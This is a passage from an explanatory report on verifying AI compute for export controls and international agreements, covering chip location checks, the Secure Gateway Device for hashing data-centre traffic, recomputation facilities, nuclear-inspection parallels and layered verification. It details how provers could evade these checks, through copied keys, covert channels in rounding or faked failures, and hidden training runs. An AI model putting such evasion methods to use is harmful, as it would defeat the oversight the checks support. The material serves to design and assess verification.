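IAPS estimated that a software-only system with at most several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even $12.5 million is 0.5% of the value of the chips in the Supermicro indictment.

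The most thorough study of the costs is *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would catch for its cost. Physical inspections never caught more per dollar than timed replies. The study describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and recommends a central system of timed replies, with inspections to follow up suspicious cases. The researchers also think that the serious shortcomings of timed replies have received too little attention.

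A simulation of this kind depends on the modellers' estimates of how often each method would catch a smuggler, and nobody can measure that yet for timed replies. The comparison is probably right for ordinary smugglers, who have to relabel boxes and move them quickly. It is less certain for a state that could afford to extract keys, because a copied key would defeat the timed reply, but an inspector could still find the empty rack.

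CSET also recommends that a third party certified by the Commerce Department run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia's own service currently does the checking.

### The back-door dispute

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over possible back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, after American politicians had proposed tracking chips. David Reber, Nvidia's security chief, replied in a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware", arguing that a secret back door is always a dangerous vulnerability, whoever it is meant for. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* quotes the post.

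A timed reply only requires the chip to sign a nonce, which gives the landmark no access to data and no way to switch the chip off, so it isn't a back door in that sense. Jacobs reports that Fleet Intelligence can't disable GPUs either. But it sends a customer's operating data to an American company, and it could reveal to a foreign government how many chips the customer has in each country. A Chinese customer also can't check the proprietary firmware inside the GPU, so proof that one program is harmless doesn't show what the rest of the chip can do.

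CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but it quotes a weaker clause, under which the act "may not be construed as requiring" mechanisms that could hinder a chip. A company could still add one voluntarily, and a later law could require one. Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose such a law next year, under which advanced chips would have to check their licence before going online. Whoever issued the licences could then switch chips off, which is much closer to what the Chinese regulator fears.

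Distrust could also reduce the number of chips the system covers. Transformer raises the possibility that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei to avoid tracked hardware. This risk seems limited for now because Huawei's chips are still well behind, but it would grow as the gap narrowed.

Verifying a chip's location also doesn't identify its user. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia without moving any of them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires a licence to export advanced chips to data centres that provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China. To enforce that rule, officials need customer records or the workload certificates described earlier, because a timed reply doesn't show who the customer is.

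### Accepting reports only from known buildings

Knowing where a machine is can also be a reason to trust its attestation. After researchers showed that an owner could forge attestation reports from Intel and AMD servers, several blockchain networks stopped accepting attestations unless somebody had confirmed that the machine was in a trustworthy place.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, explains that an Intel TDX report identifies the processor and its software but not who has physical control of the server. Google publishes the start-up firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone can run it on their own Intel server and produce a report that looks just like one from Google's data centre. Microsoft and Amazon do sign statements that tie a machine to their clouds.

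Proof of Cloud is a project by several blockchain companies to provide this evidence for other hosts. People visit a data centre, confirm that a particular processor is there under the provider's control, and record it on a public list. Services can then reject reports from processors that aren't on the list. The project also plans a cryptographic check and continuous monitoring, but neither is in use. According to the essay, the list can't yet be searched, and checking processors one at a time doesn't scale.

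Under Intel's scheme for owners to endorse their own machines, resetting a processor gives it a new identity and cancels the old endorsement, so reports forged with a key stolen before the reset would fail. Proof of Cloud lacks this feature. Intel has published the specification for its scheme but not the tools.

These schemes replace trust in a chip with trust in a building's operator and, to some extent, its government. According to the essay, the American government issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records from companies and forbid them to disclose the demand. The essay suggests that a government able to compel both the cloud company and the chipmaker could defeat the protection entirely. An AI auditor could still reasonably use a list of this kind for a safety test in a third company's data centre, but it would add little in the developer's own building.

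### Does each check depend on the other?

Put together, the two uses of location seem to go round in a circle:

- If the reply is fast and the key exists only inside the chip, then the chip is nearby.
- If the chip has always been in a guarded building, then its key probably exists only inside the chip.

An owner who copies a GPU's key can fake the GPU's location. Suppose it extracts the key, ships the GPU to China, and leaves a cheap computer with the key in an approved data centre in Singapore. The computer answers the landmark on time, so the overseer wrongly concludes that the GPU is in the approved building and, because the building is approved, wrongly trusts the key. Sending more challenges would never reveal the mistake.

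Timing is also too coarse to show which building a chip is in. A reply within 1 millisecond could come from a guarded data centre or from a garage across the road, which is why Proof of Cloud began with in-person visits.

The circle breaks if some of the evidence doesn't depend on the key:

| What the owner does | Timed reply | Inspection on site |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the chip abroad with its key inside | Too slow, or no reply | Chip missing |
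| Moves the chip abroad and leaves a copy of its key behind | Looks normal | Chip missing, unless a replica fools the inspector |
| Keeps the chip in place and forges reports with a copied key | Looks normal | Finds it only if the theft left a mark |
| Rents the chip to a banned customer | Looks normal | Looks normal |

Inspectors could start by recording each chip's key in person and sealing the server, as they would to guard against false certificates. Between visits, they could use timed replies to check with little effort that nobody has moved the chips. This check relies on the seal as evidence that nobody has copied a key, so inspectors would need to examine the seal on a later visit.

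Inspectors can also expose replica servers more easily if they bring a nonce (a fresh random number) for the server to sign, because an empty box with the right label can't sign it. A box with a stolen key could, so inspectors should also unplug the network cables and ask for a large calculation on the spot that only a real GPU could finish in time.

For AI oversight more broadly, location verification would mainly help find undeclared chips. The manufacturer has a record of every chip it makes, so if each chip had to respond to a landmark regularly from its first day of use, the overseer would have a list of chips that had stopped responding and the last known buyer of each. This wouldn't find GPUs that are already missing, and the rule would have to cover chips from every manufacturer, including Chinese manufacturers.

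## Can rivals verify each other without trusting the same chip?

In principle they can, if each side uses its own processors and the two share only parts simple enough for both to inspect, such as glass fibre. In June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues published a design of this kind, which would record a hash of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. There seems to be no working prototype yet. The design depends on guards around the building, computations that give the same result when repeated, and a site where both sides will accept the results of rerunning them.

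### Why not agree on one chip?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how hostile governments might agree on a security processor. Reviewing an existing design would be quickest, but reviewers could miss a deliberate weakness. They mention speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. Designing a new chip together would make a weakness harder to hide, because each side would have to justify every choice to the other. Even then, a factory could alter the chip in ways that a laboratory might not detect.

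Each bloc could instead make its own chip to the same specification, and the device would lock if the chips' outputs differed, much like the voting processors described earlier. But both sides must trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They hope buyers would accept security costs rising from, say, 5% to 10% of the price of the AI chip.

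Cankaya recommends that researchers give much lower priority to building processors that two rival states can both trust. He writes that nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics.

### Splitting the light

Data centres send data over longer distances as light in glass fibre. An optical splitter, in its simplest form, is two fibres with their glass cores fused together, so part of the light continues down each. It has no software or power supply, and an inspector can check it with a microscope. Another simple part, the optical isolator, lets light through in one direction only.

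Suppose the verifier installs its own processor in the prover's data centre, and the processor sends messages out of the building. The prover fears that these messages contain stolen model weights. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the prover an identical copy of each message, which the prover can compare with its own calculation of what the message should have been. The prover doesn't need to know anything about the processor, even if it contains back doors, as long as the fibre is the processor's only way out and the prover can predict everything on it.

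Passive splitting works only where the data travels as light. Inside a rack, chips mostly exchange data over copper wires, which cannot be split this way. Splitting also dims the signal, which matters most on the fastest links.

### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues call their design the Secure Gateway Device. It would sit on every link between the AI machines and the outside world, just inside the point where the data centre removes internet encryption. If the internal traffic has its own encryption, the device would hash the encrypted version and the prover would keep the keys for later.

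The first job is to clean the traffic. Each network packet carries technical fields as well as its contents, and the sender can choose some of their values freely. A dishonest prover could use those choices as a code, so the device overwrites them with random numbers. But whoever picked the random numbers could hide a code in them too, so the two sides generate them together. Each side picks a number and publishes its hash, which stops it from changing its mind. Then both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them by writing a 1 wherever the bits differ and a 0 wherever they match:

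0110 combined with 1010 gives 1100

The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number randomly. In practice, the numbers would be much longer, because the other side could guess a short one from its hash.

The gaps between packets could also encode information, so the device holds packets for perhaps 10 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule. Both sides watch the output through their own splitters to check that the device used the agreed numbers.

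Next, a processor that the verifier relies on hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends the hashes to the verifier on a separate fibre. A splitter gives the prover a copy, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else left the building. The verifier's processor could still hide a message in the timing of the hashes, so the hashes pass through a second device, controlled by the prover, that evens out the timing. Another splitter lets the verifier's processor check that this device did not alter the hashes. Each side records when the hashes arrive.

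The prover stores the full traffic, and the verifier stores only the hashes. The prover also records which questions and answers went into each hash.

Later, perhaps after months, the verifier picks some hashes at random. For each one, the prover must send the original data to a secure facility, along with the model and settings that produced it. The facility hashes the data and compares the result with the stored hash, then reruns the declared model to check that it produces the same output. A prover that has lost or altered the data can't pass the hash check.

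As with sampling servers, the number of challenges needed doesn't depend on the amount of traffic. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. But even 0.1% of a large site can be a lot of computing. If the share of hidden computing matched the share of false records, 100 GPUs would be hidden at a 100,000-GPU site. At 10^15 operations per second each, they would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year, three times the threshold in the draft treaty mentioned earlier.

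The gateway also records only what crosses the boundary, so it would not record a forbidden model that a developer trained and kept inside the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues say their design prevents the results of hidden work from getting out but does not directly prevent the work itself. To rule out hidden work, the verifier would have to show that the confirmed work left the machines no time for anything else, and the accounting for that is still imprecise.

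### Storage and cost

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage for 100,000 Hopper-generation GPUs that answer customers' questions all year. Each GPU produces 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, so the site produces 200 million. They assume the most wasteful format, in which every token travels in its own message of about 200 bytes. In a year of 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, that comes to

2 × 10^8 × 200 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.26 × 10^18 bytes

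or 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The prover would need 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes, which at €500 each would cost €22.5 million. The verifier's hashes would take up another 200 petabytes, or about €3.6 million at the same price. These figures cover one copy of the data and only the drives, but they are still less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Putting more tokens in each message and compressing the data could reduce the storage by orders of magnitude.

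Longer messages would also protect the prover's customers. If each hash covered a standard message containing one token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and find the one that matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single chip as fast as a bitcoin-mining chip could work out any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend at least ten tokens per message, or one hash for every 100 messages.

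Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a data centre's outside links would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, and taps on the much faster links between machines inside it about 0.2 to 1.5%. For a $3 billion site, that is under $300,000 for the outside links and $6 million to $45 million for the inside ones. The inside taps would record only a random sample of the traffic, but they could detect hidden training directly because the machines in a large training run constantly exchange data.

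Similar equipment already exists for other purposes. The German stock exchange uses 60 network taps in Frankfurt to record and time its traffic, and other researchers have built devices that clean packets at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues have so far only simulated their design in software, at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical data-centre link. They expect a few engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

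### What could still get out

The device can't stop every hidden message. For example, a prover could pretend that a machine had failed partway through an answer, and the point where the answer broke off would carry a little information. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 genuine hardware failures a day, so a few fake ones might go unnoticed. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about one kilobit a day could leak this way, or roughly two lines of text.

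The answers themselves could leak far more, because a model's calculations don't always come out the same. A computer rounds after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. If it keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A check that tolerates such differences also gives the prover some freedom to choose its words, and those choices can carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token, or 40 megabits per second for 200,000 busy GPUs. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could be leaked in less than three days. This is a worst case in which the prover controls every answer, but the leak is large enough to defeat the purpose of the device.

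The remedy is to make the calculation exactly repeatable. According to Cankaya, the prover would need to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model was spread across the chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes while a model is serving customers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that gives identical results however many requests the chips handle at once, reportedly with little loss of speed. If the verifier could require exact matches, most of this leak would close.

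The design works only if the prover has no other way to send data out of the building. Machines can send signals by radio, through power cables or even as heat, so the verifier has to monitor the site physically. The design also doesn't limit hidden messages going in, because customers can type anything.

### A place to recompute

The secure facility has to read the prover's secrets and report honestly to the verifier. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". Baker and colleagues would divide control of a small cluster. The verifier would supply, guard and operate the machines. The prover would control the room around them, block radio signals and check that people leaving carried no data.

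Cankaya proposes using at least three clusters, one each for the prover, the verifier and a third party, so that they don't all have to trust the same one. The clusters would have hardware and software from different suppliers and sit inside the prover's data centre with no connection to the outside. Splitters would give all the clusters the same data, each would redo the calculation, and a result would leave only if they all agreed. The result would normally be very short, such as confirmation that the challenged hashes raised no problem.

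If the clusters disagreed, no data would leave and an investigation would begin. A dishonest cluster could deliberately cause a disagreement to send a one-bit message, so the two sides would have to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate. Even a few leaked bits could matter, because the verifier's machines would be reading the prover's weights. But the installation might fit in three racks, so guards could watch it much more closely than an entire data centre.

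Each cluster also needs fast GPUs, which neither side can fully trust. Cankaya would connect them to a very small processor that the relevant side does trust. This processor would give the GPU the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, then compare the GPU's answer with the prover's. A compromised GPU couldn't copy an answer it had never received, so it would have to do the calculation.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the facility. They prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the prover could show that a certain model gave a certain answer without sending the data to anyone else's machine. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a 2,048-token calculation by a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 3,200 proofs would take one GPU about 30 days, or 30 GPUs about one day. That is feasible,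 but frontier models are much larger. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, so their results don't exactly match a GPU's, which are rounded differently.

### What nuclear inspectors built

Arms control specialists have faced a similar problem with warheads. The National Academies note that warheads were long thought unsuitable for direct monitoring because they are small, easy to hide and secret. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds weapons plutonium, but the radiation that would prove it also reveals details of the weapon's design.

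The usual solution was an information barrier, in which a shielded enclosure holds the detectors and the computer that interprets their readings, and the inspector sees only whether the object passed. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* describes a concept in which every part that could contain classified information stays behind the barrier.

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. Their experts provisionally agreed on technical requirements for a measuring system, AVNG, and drafted a model legal agreement. The project ended when the political climate changed in both countries, but scientists continued the technical work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

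Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, explains that the AVNG system checked whether plutonium was present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below an agreed limit, and whether the mass was above another. Russian specialists built the barrier in several layers so that the data would stay protected if one layer failed. The two countries had similar ideas about what to protect, and their barriers turned out much alike.

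The inspectors had no complete way to know that AVNG had not been rigged. Luke assumes the host country would provide the equipment, because it has its own safety and security rules. The main check was for both sides to test the device together on plutonium samples of known composition. Luke concedes this was not ideal, and a rigged device could presumably give correct results whenever it detected a known sample.

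Network traffic is easier to verify than warheads in one respect. Two honest processors given the same data must produce the same hash, so any difference shows that something is wrong, whereas two honest radiation detectors can disagree because radiation counts vary randomly. Each side can therefore record the evidence on its own processor without trusting the other's. The recomputation facility still has the same problem as warhead inspection, because machines that serve the verifier have to read the prover's secrets.

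Luke's practical lessons also apply to AI. Joint design worked because the experts had a narrow task, met twice a year and held monthly calls, but it took so long that many of the people involved were replaced. Cankaya wants the facility to run any check the two sides might later need, including AI agents that judge what a model was used for. A first version would be much closer to AVNG if it answered one narrow question, such as whether the model was on an approved list.

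Nuclear researchers have moved towards cryptography. Research & Development World describes CONFIDANTE, a way for an inspector to verify a warhead in real time without seeing design data. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport", a chain of cryptographic commitments covering a warhead's whole life, which a treaty partner could later challenge. The Secure Gateway Device works in much the same way, with a commitment first and a challenge later.

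### Six layers

Baker and colleagues treat their six ways of checking a claim, three technical and three that depend on people, as layers of evidence, so that an agreement doesn't depend on any one of them. Site inspections, cameras and satellite images would support these layers, but Baker and colleagues don't count them as layers because they think a state could get around these measures if they were used alone.

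A complete layer has to establish accuracy, policy adherence and completeness. Baker and colleagues split completeness in two, because the verifier must rule out both undeclared work at known data centres and undeclared data centres. A cheater will exploit whichever of these four tasks the verifier does worst, so perfect taps at every declared site would not help against a secret one.

To hide a large training run at a declared site, a developer would have to make its chips sign false workload certificates, make its network traffic consistent with them, and disguise its power use. It would also have to keep its staff quiet, and there could be hundreds of them. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, 222 of them "core". If the developer needed altered chips, it would also need help from a manufacturer. A specialist interviewed by Baker and colleagues said that many of a manufacturer's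 employees would normally know about a change to an existing design.

If the layers fail independently, combining them is very effective. Suppose each layer has a 30% chance of missing the violation. Three layers would all miss it 2.7% of the time, and six would miss it 0.07% of the time. But suppose there is also a chance s that a single weakness defeats every layer at once. With k layers that each miss the violation with probability m, the chance that all of them miss it is

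s + (1 − s) × mᵏ

If there is a 10% chance that a common weakness defeats every layer, three layers miss the violation 12.4% of the time and six miss it 10.1% of the time. After the first few layers, removing a common weakness helps more than adding another layer.

| Common weakness | Layers it affects | Evidence that might survive |
|---|---|---|
| The prover controls the building and can reach the equipment | Chips, network taps, power sensors | Staff, intelligence, inspectors who find the tampering |
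| The data centre is secret | Network taps, power sensors, and chips that nobody has registered | Staff, intelligence, records of chip sales |
| The recomputation facility is dishonest or faulty | Network taps, power sensors | Chips' own certificates, staff, intelligence |
| Somebody breaks a signature algorithm that several devices use | Chips, and any taps or sensors that sign their data with it | Hashes both sides have already stored, staff, intelligence |
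| Only a few loyal people know | Whistleblowers, interviews, some intelligence | Chips, network taps, power sensors |

Power and network evidence would both rely on recomputation to check what the developer declared, so they aren't fully independent. Attestation and a power meter are a better pair, because an interposer that falsifies attestation doesn't change how much electricity the GPUs use. The evidence for power metering is still thin, though, because both *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) and the earlier test of disguised training relied on measurements from an Nvidia H200.

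The layers that rely on people depend least on the technical ones, and they could start soonest because they need no new equipment. But they may weaken over time. Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce the number of people needed to develop a model, and AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. A project that once needed hundreds of engineers might eventually need a few dozen, few enough for a government to vet and watch.

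If the two sides can't build enough layers they trust, they can fall back on cruder methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that states could give each other full visibility into what their chips are running, or turn to the last resort mentioned earlier and switch the chips off under inspection. Full visibility would expose the secrets that the gateway and the recomputation facility are meant to protect. Switching the chips off needs almost no trust in electronics, but it would end the permitted uses of AI that make the chips worth having.
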